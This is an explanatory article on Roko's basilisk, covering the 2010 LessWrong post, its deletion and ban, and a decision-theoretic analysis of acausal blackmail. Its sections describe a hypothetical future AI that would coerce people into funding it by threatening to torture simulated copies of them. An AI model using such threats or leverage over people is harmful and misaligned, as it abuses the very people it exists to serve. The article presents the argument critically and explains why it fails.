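# Roko's basilisk: the threat to torture simulated copies, its deletion and its reputation

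## The forum, its hopes for AI and the ideas behind the argument

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a powerful future artificial intelligence (AI), even a well-meaning one, might punish people who knew it could exist and did too little to help create it. People also use the name for the AI itself. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the subject. The argument then spread elsewhere, usually as a story about an AI that tortures simulated copies of people. These copies would be computer reconstructions of people's minds, detailed enough to think and feel as the originals do.

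Roko wrote for readers who had spent a year or more arguing about superintelligent machines and puzzles in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Without that background, it is hard to see why anyone took the argument seriously enough to write it down or to delete it.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong opened in February 2009. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher and writer born in 1979, seeded it with essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that he and the economist Robin Hanson had run since late 2006. The forum's declared subject was how to think better, but Yudkowsky also wanted it to help AI safety research. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, he had started a mailing list called SL4 around 2001 and grown exasperated with how people on it reasoned. He left to work on AI safety,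 made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the habits of thought he believed such research needed. The forum was fairly small, drawing little more than 15,000 page views a day even at its peak after 2010.

The research was the work of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined his side finding the money and the people, solving the technical problems and starting a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human mind) before anyone less careful did.

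Its budget was not enormous. In 2007 the institute ran a $400,000 matching drive, backed by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, to fund research on "safe, stable self-improving systems", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). For 2010 it wanted $200,000, and five sponsors put up half of that to match other people's gifts until the end of February, according to MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009). Donors could choose which grant proposal to fund, and much of the work was modest, such as writing academic papers, hosting visiting fellows and raising the profile of AI risk. The institute promised donors "unusually good philanthropic returns", by which it meant better odds of a good singularity and lower odds of human extinction. LessWrong's readers also saw the request for donations, and in the last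 week of February the drive was still $11,840 short.

Anyone who believed that pitch had to conclude that each dollar they didn't donate slightly raised the risk of extinction. Roko's argument is about people who accepted this reasoning and kept their money anyway.

### What a good AI would want

Roko's post uses several terms from these discussions. LessWrong's users mostly used *singularity* to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, the better version makes further improvements faster, and machines soon far surpass human intelligence. A "positive" singularity is one that goes well for humanity. An *existential risk*, or "x-risk", is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

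The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *singleton* refers to a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) required that this agency be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful friendly machine would qualify. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry connects this idea to the singularity, since an AI that had gone through an intelligence explosion could become a singleton. Nobody could overrule such an AI, so a great deal would depend on its goals.

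*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent AI that reliably preserves human values. He did not think good intentions were enough to build one. In one of his examples, an AI trained to make humans smile ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also did not trust programmers to write a list of moral rules, because they would leave something out and the AI would follow the list anyway.

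His alternative was *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), the proposal that such an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A grants his request without helping him. He would have asked for B if he had known. CEV extends this reasoning to all of humanity, and to moral questions as well as factual ones. The AI would act only where people's corrected wishes agree, would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and would shut down safely if it found no meaningful agreement.

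Yudkowsky did not promise that the result would be kind. If most people turned out to be selfish at heart, he wrote, their combined wishes might produce a rule allowing anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He called this sort of outcome "a real possibility" and preferred to guard against it with a human check before the AI acted, rather than by building his own morality into the AI. So Yudkowsky had raised the worry that CEV might permit something dreadful before Roko did. But the same passage gives a reason to doubt the particular horror Roko had in mind, because Yudkowsky thought ordinary selfishness would stop even a nasty humanity from voting itself into everlasting hell.

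He also thought guessing what CEV would decide was a waste of time, and on SL4 he set fees for it, payable to the institute: $10 for 48 hours of argument, $50 for a month, $200 for a year and $1,000 for a pass until the singularity. Pointing out a genuine problem was free, but he promised to charge anyone who passed off speculation as a problem. It is unclear whether Roko's post would have counted as speculation or a genuine problem.

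### Minds that could run on a computer

Yudkowsky and many others on the forum held that a person's mind is the pattern of information processing in their brain, whatever material does the processing. On this view, a computer running the same pattern would have the same mind, and since computers can copy patterns, someone could copy a person. Many philosophers reject this view.

The usual illustration was "uploading", which the roboticist Hans Moravec discussed in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes a version in which microscopic machines scan a neuron, replace its workings with artificial parts that do the same job, and move on to the next neuron. When they have finished the whole brain, an outside computer reads its state and continues the brain's processing from there. The patient could in theory stay awake throughout. Yudkowsky set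 aside the question of whether the upload would be "really you" or "just a copy" because his theory of choice did not depend on it.

The pattern view had already raised a problem for CEV. An AI has to model people to work out what they would want, and in 2004 Yudkowsky was often asked what would happen if a model were so detailed that it became a person. He answered that the AI could perhaps use rougher models and accept some loss of accuracy, but he worried that this restriction might bias the results or stop the process from getting started.

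### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky's theory of choice grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A superintelligent Predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor has already predicted your choice. If it expected you to take only box B, it put the million inside, and if it expected you to take both, it left box B empty. Nothing you do now can change the contents. You have watched the Predictor play a thousand games like this, and it was right every time.

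*Causal decision theory* is the rule that one should choose the act with the best effects, and its followers take both boxes. Taking both yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is in box B, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is not, so it is worth an extra $1,000 either way. This is awkward for the theory because its followers leave with $1,000, while people who take only box B leave with $1,000,000. Causal theorists answer that the Predictor rewards irrationality, as if it paid people to believe that the sky is green.

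Some of the disagreement may come from the puzzle itself. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, found that the two recommendations rest on different assumptions about how the player's choice and the prediction are linked. Yudkowsky illustrates the link by describing how a Predictor could work. In his example, Andy is a person whose mind already runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, make the copy the same offer, and watch what it does. They fill box B if the copy takes only that box and leave it empty otherwise. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m.

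The contents are fixed by then, as causal theorists insist. But Andy and his copy are carrying out the same computation from the same starting point, so they must reach the same answer, just as two working calculators must give the same result for 678 × 987, however far apart they are. If Andy takes both boxes, his copy did too, so the million won't be there.

*Timeless decision theory* (TDT) is Yudkowsky's rule that people should choose as if they were deciding the result of their reasoning everywhere it is run or predicted. If Andy's reasoning leads him to take only box B, it led the copy to do the same, and he gets $1 million. If it leads him to take both boxes, the copy also took both, and he gets $1,000. He therefore takes only box B. This is still the better choice if the Predictor makes a few mistakes. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, people who take one box average $999,000 and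 people who take both average $2,000. Yudkowsky also argued that the Predictor need not run a full copy, just as a person can know that the numbers from 1 to 100 total 5,050 without adding up every one.

Timeless decision theory was still unfinished when Roko used it. Yudkowsky had outlined it on the forum in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and a contributor who had given up waiting for the full account tried to build a substitute in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asking readers to imagine being an AI that can inspect its own source code. By the end of September 2010, two months after Roko's post, forum users were discussing Yudkowsky's long paper, but even there he put off stating the algorithm formally. The institute was still looking for a satisfactory theory five years later, when Soares and Fallenstein (2015) described the faults of the standard theories in *Toward Idealized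 Decision Theory* and suggested where to look next.

### Playing against a copy of oneself

The same split appears in the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. The payoffs here come from the LessWrong wiki's article on Roko's basilisk, where the other player is an exact copy of you.

| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
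|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You get $0, your copy gets $15 |
| **You defect** | You get $15, your copy gets $0 | $1 each |

A causal decision theorist defects against an exact copy, because defecting pays $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the copy defects. The copy reasons identically, so both end up with $1. A timeless decision theorist recognizes that exact copies will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, and therefore cooperates.

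A closely related idea is *acausal trade*, a bargain between agents who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of the other. "Acausal" means that neither party's choice causes the other's. Such a bargain is much harder for strangers than for copies. According to LessWrong, both must be using TDT, and this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If they could meet these conditions, distance in space or time would be no obstacle, and one of them could live long before the other. Roko's argument replaces the bargain with a threat.

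*Precommitment* means binding oneself in advance to an act that one may later have no reason to carry out. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. In Newcomb's problem, even a causal decision theorist would make an unbreakable resolution to take only box B if they could do so before the Predictor makes its guess, because a resolution made then would cause the million to be in the box.

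However, a commitment sometimes helps only if the other side can tell that it exists. Yudkowsky borrows a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which Row moves first and Column moves second. Column always does better by exploiting Row, so Row plays safe and each scores 2. If Column could commit to holding back and Row knew about it, Row would score 4 and Column 3. If Column makes the commitment privately, Row still plays safe and Column drops to 1, its worst result. It is hard to make a commitment known to someone who lives before you do.

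### Basilisks and information hazards

In legend, a basilisk is a reptile that kills with a glance. The science-fiction writer David Langford gave the word a modern use in his 1988 short story "BLIT", in which a terrorist puts up a basilisk, an image that instantly kills anyone who sees it by forcing the mind into thoughts it is incapable of thinking. On LessWrong, the word came to mean any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it. Roko's argument was called a basilisk because the AI would supposedly single out people who had thought about it, so merely reading the post would put the reader in danger.

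The more general term is *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information. A standard example is instructions for making a virus deadlier, which cause harm when somebody follows them. LessWrong's users also apply the term to ideas that harm whoever learns them, even if nobody acts on them. Warning people about such an idea is awkward, because explaining the danger in any detail spreads the idea.

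## What Roko posted in July 2010 and how it was removed

Another LessWrong contributor, Stuart Armstrong, had connected blackmail with timeless decision theory before Roko did. In March 2010 he wrote a post called "The Blackmail Equation" about *acausal blackmail*, in which the parties exchange no messages and the threat works, if at all, only because the victim predicts it. Armstrong presented it as a consequence of Yudkowsky's theory, which Yudkowsky had explained at a Singularity Institute workshop. By July, people at the institute, where Roko was an intern, were discussing something close to the basilisk among themselves. A friend who had shared rooms with Roko in Oxford later called his post a garbled version of the friend's own research.

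Much of this history comes from RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* (2021). RationalWiki is a skeptical wiki whose editors are hostile to LessWrong, but its article quotes and summarizes more of the deleted post than LessWrong's own account does, and the two accounts agree on the post's central paragraph. Copies of the post also survive outside the forum, and Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* (2026) cites one.

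### The altruist's burden

On 22 July 2010, Roko argued in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (Roko, 2010) that people who give a lot to charity suffer for it in their private lives. He wrote that markets reward selfish people for doing things that others value, but charity has no such mechanism. In his account, a generous donor helps billions of strangers by a tiny amount each but leaves a few friends, partners and children worse off. The strangers don't notice the help, while the people close to the donor notice their loss and retaliate.

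The idea came from public choice theory, the economic study of politics. A small group with a lot at stake will lobby hard for a subsidy, while millions of taxpayers who lose a few cents each won't bother to resist. Roko thought donors were in the opposite position to the small group, since each gave up a lot for a benefit spread across everyone, and he called this the altruist's burden.

His evidence was mostly personal. An important figure in the existential risk movement, whom he refused to name, had a partner who wanted more focus on the relationship and less on the movement. Roko's own relations with his family had worsened, and his friends thought he was weird. He added that believing the world is in grave danger, when only a select few understand this, makes a person feel like a cult member. He also cited psychology experiments on status and romance, but admitted they were weak evidence.

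Many commenters were unconvinced. Some pointed out that giving 5% of your income to a charity your friends have heard of doesn't ruin anybody's life. Roko accepted this, and wrote that there would be no problem if people who worried about human extinction could limit themselves to 5% of their spare mental energy, but he thought they couldn't.

Others doubted that the Singularity Institute deserved any money. One skeptic asked how anyone could spend everything they had on getting Friendly AI sooner, and was told it was easy: donate 100% of your disposable income to the institute. The skeptic also suggested that the institute could spend its funds on parties, since a lack of money wasn't what held back mathematical breakthroughs. Yudkowsky apparently took part too, judging from the replies, and took offense at the suggestion that he could do his research in his spare time. Roko was about to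 discuss people like these.

### The Quantum Billionaire Trick

The next day Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He meant it as an answer to his own problem of how to do everything you can for the cause without wrecking your life. The threat from a future AI was only part of the post, which also covered gambling, acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches of reality and, according to Wikipedia, Elon Musk.

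The threat appears in a single paragraph. Roko wrote that if a positive singularity happened, the resulting singleton "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of this punishment would lead people to give more, which would make a positive singularity more likely. He thought CEV might do this if it made its decisions acausally.

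The AI in Roko's argument was the one the institute hoped to build, working as intended. RationalWiki explains the AI's motive by noting that more than 150,000 people die every day. If the AI could have saved them, each day of delay means many preventable deaths. A utilitarian AI, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, might therefore consider a threat justified if it led to the AI being built sooner. Roko agreed that punishing donors would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

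Roko was less clear about whom the AI would punish. Under the 100% rule, taken literally, it would punish practically everyone who had heard of existential risk, because Roko had written the day before that he knew of nobody who gave even 99.5% of their disposable income to any charity. But a few lines after stating the rule, he imagined a "living hell" for a smaller group, perhaps the least generous half of the people already working to reduce existential risk, while people who had ignored the subject would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty". In both versions, the AI would punish people who had tried to help and spare those who had been indifferent.

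Roko also thought that if you took the threat seriously and gave more to avoid it, you would show that threats work on you, making the AI even more likely to want to punish you. He wondered whether future AIs would single out people who had wondered about being punished. His central paragraph does not mention simulated copies, but in RationalWiki's summary of the post, the AI simulates donors to predict what they will do and then punishes the simulations.

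Roko's proposed way out was to buy a lottery ticket. The plan relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky considered plainly correct. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, called an Everett branch after the physicist Hugh Everett, so some version of you wins the lottery however long the odds. If you buy the ticket with a firm commitment to donate all your winnings to AI research, that version will donate a fortune, and Roko thought this would fulfill your side of the bargain with the AI. A commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, and he answered "sure".

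The trick doesn't raise much money. Suppose a $1 ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning $50 million. The winner donates $50 million but exists in only one in 100 million branches, so the average donation across all branches is 50 cents, less than the dollar you could have donated directly. An AI that wanted as much money as possible spent on existential risk would have no obvious reason to accept the ticket as payment, unless it judged people by how much they had committed to give rather than how much they were likely to give.

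Roko did not think small probabilities were much of an objection. When a commenter thought even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, he asked why it should be so small and added that 10^50 lives were at stake. One billionth of that is still 10^41 lives. This way of reasoning was common on the forum, and with numbers this large it can make almost any scenario seem worth worrying about.

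### The mob with pitchforks

Roko was arguing against the institute's plan, though retellings often turn his post into an appeal for donations. One commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" storming the institute's gates rather than more donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to threaten people trying to reduce existential risk.

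LessWrong describes his conclusion more broadly, as a claim that nobody should ever build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values, because such an AI would end up harming the things humans value. Either way, Roko treated the punishment as a reason to reject the design. He could consistently oppose building such an AI and still buy a lottery ticket to protect himself in case someone built it.

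LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, and this one's score was −8 at some point before it was deleted. According to RationalWiki, some commenters complained that reading the post had made them more likely targets, but the comments were also full of refutations. According to LessWrong, users broadly rejected the argument. Readers could have voted the post down because they thought it was wrong or because they wished they hadn't read it.

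One commenter, jimrandomh, compared the idea to the deadly image in David Langford's story "BLIT". For months afterwards, users mostly called it "the Forbidden Post". The user cousin_it seems to have been the first to write "Roko's basilisk", in February 2011.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Beth Singler, 2018) dates the reply to 24 July. He quoted Roko's remark that someone at the institute had suffered terrible nightmares over the idea, called Roko an idiot and switched to capital letters. He wrote that people must not think in sufficient detail about superintelligences deciding whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to carry out the threat.

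He seems to have meant that an AI has no reason to threaten someone who cannot predict it. If you could predict it in detail, your choices might depend on what it would do to you, so it might gain from a policy of punishing you. He advised accepting any acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. He admitted that nobody could prove this formally until timeless decision theory was better developed, but thought it should be obvious anyway. He thought people should leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a Friendly AI, which could probably also take away whatever a blackmailer hoped to gain.

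Yudkowsky said he was banning the post to keep it from giving people horrible nightmares and from giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail readers "dumb enough" to think about them in sufficient detail. He added that he doubted anyone that dumb would know the detail required, and that he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

He was also furious that Roko had published the idea. He wrote that it takes a really clever person to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that he was disheartened that someone so clever had not kept quiet. He explained to readers puzzled by his capital letters that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do extremely evil things.

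Yudkowsky deleted the post and the entire discussion within four hours, by RationalWiki's count. He wrote in a notice that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be enough to justify removing it even if everything discussed there was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to drop the subject, promised to ban any comments about it and ended with "KILLTHREAD", an expression from his old mailing list, SL4.

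Some readers missed all of this. Under the post of 22 July, one asked how the article's score had gone from −8 to +8, and a second reader explained that the −8 belonged to a related article that had since disappeared. A third had heard about a banned topic and asked what it was.

Roko left the forum. RationalWiki's editors write that he deleted all his posts and comments when he left, but LessWrong's *psychology of altruism* page still lists the 22 July post under his name, with 101 comments.

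### Policing the ban

The ban covered arguments against the basilisk as well as for it. Moderators periodically searched the forum and deleted any they found, leaving some pages full of "comment deleted" markers. Most of the deleted comments explained why the threat would fail, so the people most worried by the idea could no longer read the best arguments against it.

In December 2010 a thread about academic careers, *Best career models for doing research?*, turned into an argument about the policy. One user had mentioned Roko's post in a comment, asking for a chance to edit the comment if it went too far, and was confused when nobody replied. A moderator had deleted the comment, but its author could still see it while logged in and had received no notice. Another user called this "kinda creepy", although someone else doubted that anyone had designed the software to work that way. A different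 comment deleted from the thread remained readable in full on its author's profile page, so the author replaced the text with a single dot.

Opponents of the ban disliked having to trust Yudkowsky's judgment on a site meant to help everyone improve their own. One conceded that he was honest and very intelligent, but wanted a thorough discussion before accepting that he was right. A defender of the ban replied that a public discussion would only spread the idea. The same defender considered the fuss about Yudkowsky's mistakes a bigger problem than the mistakes, and pointed out that he had banned only one post.

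Another critic argued that a correct theory of Friendly AI shouldn't contain dangerous ideas. Yudkowsky evidently replied that this was "pretty much correct in this case", and that Roko's original post "was, in fact, wrong". He wrote that a correctly programmed Friendly AI should not be a threat, although people could misuse a theory of how to build one. Someone then asked whether he knew more about decision theory than he had disclosed, or was refusing to accept any theory with such unpleasant consequences. The question was fair, because he had admitted in July that he had no proof.

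One user tried to end the ban by threatening to increase the risk of human extinction. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel (2010) wrote that seven weeks earlier they had precommitted to raising existential risk by 0.0001% whenever someone censored a post or comment on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had just censored a post or comment, and the user estimated that the risk rose 20 minutes later.

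waitingforgodel believed that a simple law would appeal to American conservatives and make the first powerful AI more likely to be unfriendly. The user planned to respond to each deletion with an email, or perhaps a phone call, drawing attention to this law. The user was also improving a program to detect deleted comments and building a website to republish them.

If the figure meant an extra one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone then alive, it came to about 7,000 expected deaths per deletion. An email seems unlikely to have had an effect that large, but according to RationalWiki, LessWrong took the threat seriously. Yudkowsky didn't give in, and in July he had recommended the same policy for blackmail by superintelligences. Other users voted the announcement down to −75. Unlike Roko's AI, waitingforgodel lived at the same time as the target of the blackmail and could simply announce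 the threat.

Nearly five months after the deletion, Roko posted in the same December thread under a new username, and he apparently still took the basilisk seriously. He wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", or even come across the link that first led him to read about transhumanism and the singularity. He regretted acquiring mental tools that could do him so much harm through a moment's carelessness. He put the probability of that harm at something like 1 in 500, which he did not consider very small.

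Another comment, almost certainly his, describes a broader disillusionment. He wrote that in five years on these subjects, including time at the institute and in Oxford, he had mainly learned that most people are selfish and irrational, that anyone who tries to help them bears the whole burden, and that the future is "an impending train wreck". He no longer thought this knowledge was worth five years of his life. Yet elsewhere in the thread he was still calculating in galaxies. He divided the 80 billion in the observable universe by the number of seconds in a century and concluded that every second's delay in starting the right research would lose about 25 of them.

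People went on discussing the basilisk for years in posts so cryptic that outsiders could barely follow them. About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored Reddit thread for LessWrong users and finally joined the discussion there. He tried to rename the basilisk "the Babyfucker", but the name did not catch on. RationalWiki's editors complain that he kept telling his opponents their arguments were flawed without explaining why.

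### Yudkowsky's explanation in 2014

In August 2014 Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit, which LessWrong quotes at length. He said he had been foolish to yell at Roko and delete the post. He wrote that he had been caught off guard, and was shocked that someone would believe he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it, and then promptly post it on the public internet. He considered it common sense not to spread potential information hazards, because spreading them is "a crappy thing to do to someone".

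Yudkowsky also insisted that he had never believed Roko's version. It was obvious to him that no AI based on CEV would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea, so he ignored that part and immediately thought about the whole family of similar scenarios. He feared that some variant might really be dangerous. He thought he had made a further mistake by not telling readers that this was what he meant.

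Much of this fits what he wrote in 2010. His angry comment was about "superintelligences" in general, and he never said that an AI based on CEV would carry out the punishment. The only Friendly AI he mentioned was supposed to protect people from blackmail. He was as indignant in 2010 about Roko's decision to publish as he was four years later. The December thread also supports his account, because in it he called Roko's post wrong long before the press took an interest in it.

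The 2014 account also explains why moderators removed refutations. Yudkowsky thought that people with expert knowledge of an information hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why it doesn't work, because someone cleverer might see how to repair it. This reasoning is at least consistent, but it meant that frightened readers had to take his word that they were safe.

Yudkowsky's stated certainty is harder to reconcile with what he wrote in 2010. In 2014 he described Roko's scenario as "obviously wrong". In the deletion notice he had written only that the issues discussed were "hopefully" not true, and in his angry comment he had credited Roko with the cleverness needed for a genuinely dangerous thought. These statements are consistent if the notice covered every variant that came up in the comments and the dangerous thought was one of those variants, which is roughly what Yudkowsky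 said he had meant. But nobody reading his comment in July 2010 could have known that, and many reasonable readers would have concluded that he thought Roko's idea had some merit.

Yudkowsky's two accounts also emphasize different reasons for the ban. In 2010 he put nightmares first, and his notice said that the harm to readers was sufficient reason by itself. In 2014 he wrote mainly about the principle of not spreading hazards. The two reasons are compatible, but the earlier one is easier to defend because it doesn't require believing that some version of acausal blackmail might work.

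By this time he thought the deletion itself was "a huge mistake", as he wrote in another Reddit comment. He also repeated that the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped to create it was about zero, and that he had never said otherwise.

### The end of the ban

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, more than five years after the deletion, and published a wiki page explaining the argument and the moderation dispute. By then so many people outside the forum knew about the basilisk that the ban served no purpose. Moderators kept the right to remove particularly poor discussions.

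Roko has since tried to leave the forum's ideas behind. On Twitter in 2020, he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible rewards and punishments are so great. He thought both arguments fail for the same reason. There are many possible gods, and some might punish you for worshipping the wrong one. Likewise, for every imaginary AI that punishes people who didn't help build it, you can imagine another that punishes those who did.

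## How the threat is meant to work and where it fails

Roko's AI would come into existence only after the people it wanted to influence had decided how much to give, so it couldn't tell them its demands, as an ordinary blackmailer must. The threat would have to reach them through their own predictions of what the AI would do.

### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice is alive today and Bob is an AI that somebody will switch on long after she has made her will. If Alice leaves Bob a large sum of money, its program will make it do things she would like; otherwise, it will do things she would hate. Alice has somehow obtained an exact copy of the program. She reads it, sees what Bob will do in either case, and leaves Bob the money, even though Bob doesn't exist yet and has sent her no message.

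For the threat to work, Alice has to be fairly sure that Bob, the future AI, will exist. She also has to understand its program well enough to see that it treats people who give in differently from people who don't, and that it will carry out the punishment even though by then this can't change her decision.

Bob also has to find out whether Alice paid and be able to hurt her or something she cares about. The story involves simulated copies because she may well be dead. Bob has to know, too, how she would respond to an accurate prediction of its behavior. If Alice never thought about Bob, or imagined it so vaguely that her picture didn't depend on what Bob was really like, a policy of punishing her couldn't have given her a reason to pay.

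The threat also depends on Bob's decision theory. If Bob were a causal decision theorist, it would have no reason to punish Alice, because her choice would be over and hurting her would change nothing. Alice would learn this from Bob's program and keep her money. If Bob used timeless decision theory, it would regard Alice's study of its program as another run of its own reasoning, like Andy's copy in Newcomb's problem. Bob's decision to punish people who don't pay would therefore also determine what Alice predicts it will do.

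Computer programs can coordinate in this way. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses programs called FairBots, which play the prisoner's dilemma by searching for a proof that their opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two FairBots on separate computers, set to print their answers at the same moment, would each prove that the other will cooperate before either had printed anything. Neither has any causal effect on the other, yet a FairBot can never cooperate with a program that defects. But FairBots can read each other's source code, while Alice would have to read a program that nobody has written yet.

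### A worked example

Some made-up numbers illustrate when the threat would be worth making. A donation leaves the reader 10 units worse off and the AI 100 units better off. Punishment leaves the reader 1,000 units worse off and the AI 5 units worse off, because it uses resources the AI could have spent on something else.

| | Reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader donates** | −10 | +100 |
| **The reader keeps the money and the AI does nothing** | 0 | 0 |
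| **The reader keeps the money and the AI punishes** | −1,000 | −5 |

An AI that follows causal decision theory never punishes, because by the time it exists, the reader has already either donated or kept the money. If the reader donated, the AI already has its 100. If the reader kept the money, the AI loses 5 by punishing and nothing by doing nothing.

An AI using timeless decision theory would compare whole policies. If its policy is to punish everyone who doesn't donate, it gains 100 from each reader who gives in, without having to punish them. It loses 5 by punishing each reader who refuses, and gains nothing from readers who would have donated anyway. The threat therefore benefits the AI only when used against people who would give in to it.

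If the AI can't tell these people from the others, it has to judge the policy by its average result. Suppose a fraction q of readers would give in and the rest would refuse. The policy then gains the AI an average of 100q − 5(1 − q) per reader, which is positive only if q is greater than 1/21 (about 4.8%).

A naive reader treats the chance of punishment as fixed, like the chance of rain. If donating means a loss of 10 and being punished means a loss of 1,000, the reader should donate whenever the chance of punishment is above 1%. At Roko's figure of 1 in 500, the expected loss from keeping the money is only 2, so the reader should keep it. But the punishment could just as well be a loss of 10,000, which raises the expected loss at the same odds to 20, and then the reader should donate.

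An AI that follows causal decision theory is harmless, but a reader who follows it can still give in to the threat. If such a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that some other kind of AI will punish people for not donating, they will donate, because keeping the money would bring an expected loss of 20.

### Would the AI go through with it?

Many LessWrong users objected that punishing people afterwards would waste resources. Yudkowsky called this "the most blatant obstacle" in his 2014 account, but he didn't think it settled the matter. Many theorists doubt that rational agents must always defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and he pointed out that most theories that let agents cooperate there, including his own, could also give an AI a reason to carry out its threats.

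An AI that started with causal decision theory might also rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that such an AI would change its reasoning to do well in Newcomb-like problems that began after the rewrite, but would still treat earlier ones as beyond its influence. Roko's donors made their choices before the AI first ran, so rewriting itself would never give it a motive to punish them. It would have that motive only if its designers gave it something like timeless decision theory from the start, or if it adopted the theory for some other reason.

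A worried LessWrong user suggests such a reason in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post that answers the usual objections. The AI might want to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. It would then care about any policy that makes its creation more likely, even if the policy works through shared reasoning rather than causation. This is conceivable, but it requires the AI to have an unusual goal as well as an unusual decision theory.

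Even an AI with both would rather bluff, an obstacle Yudkowsky explained in more detail than the others. If Alice pays, Bob gets 100 whether or not it would have punished her. If she doesn't pay, Bob saves 5 by leaving her alone. Bob's best policy is to make her believe the threat and then never carry it out, just as the best result in a prisoner's dilemma comes from convincing the other player that you will cooperate and then defecting. Alice should pay only if she can distinguish an AI that will punish her from one that is bluffing.

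The worried user replies that the AI may not be free to bluff. If its decision and the human's prediction come from the same reasoning, the AI can't reject the conclusion without making the prediction wrong. That is true, but the prediction may be wrong. A frightened reader concludes that punishment makes sense for the AI, while the AI recognizes that punishing would lower its payoff by 5 and change nothing.

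The same post suggests that the AI could lose less by punishing people in only a small, random fraction of possible worlds. In the worked example, punishing one time in ten would reduce the AI's expected loss from 5 to 0.5 and the reader's from 1,000 to 100. A naive reader would then donate only if the chance of meeting such an AI were above 10%, instead of 1%. The AI could make up for this by making the punishment ten times worse, but that would presumably increase its own loss.

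### Could anyone predict it well enough?

Yudkowsky thought two AIs that knew each other extremely well might be able to rule out bluffing, but he didn't think a human could. As far as he knew, nobody, himself included, had the knowledge needed to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He also asked why anyone would go to so much trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to hurt them.

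RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* compares a person modeling a superintelligence to an ant modeling a human. The worried user answers that a person would only have to understand the small part of the AI's mind that decides whether to punish, and that the argument for punishing is simple enough for humans to follow.

You can predict that a chess program will value its queen more than a pawn without being able to predict its moves. In the same way, you might predict that an AI would like to have been built sooner. But this only tells you that it would value the donation at 100. To be blackmailed, you also have to know that it would give up 5 to punish you after the donation can no longer arrive. That depends on details that a simple picture of the AI leaves out: its decision theory, what it knows about you and what it thinks you know about it.

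Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles he was deliberately not discussing. The worried user wonders whether he had more arguments or only wanted to reassure people. Nobody else can weigh arguments he hasn't given, so they shouldn't count for much either way.

### Refusing to pay

In 2010 Yudkowsky advised people to ignore all acausal blackmail, and the worked example shows why that could help. An AI that can predict Alice's refusal would lose 5 by punishing her and gain nothing. It therefore has no reason to adopt the policy in her case, so she keeps her 10 and goes unpunished.

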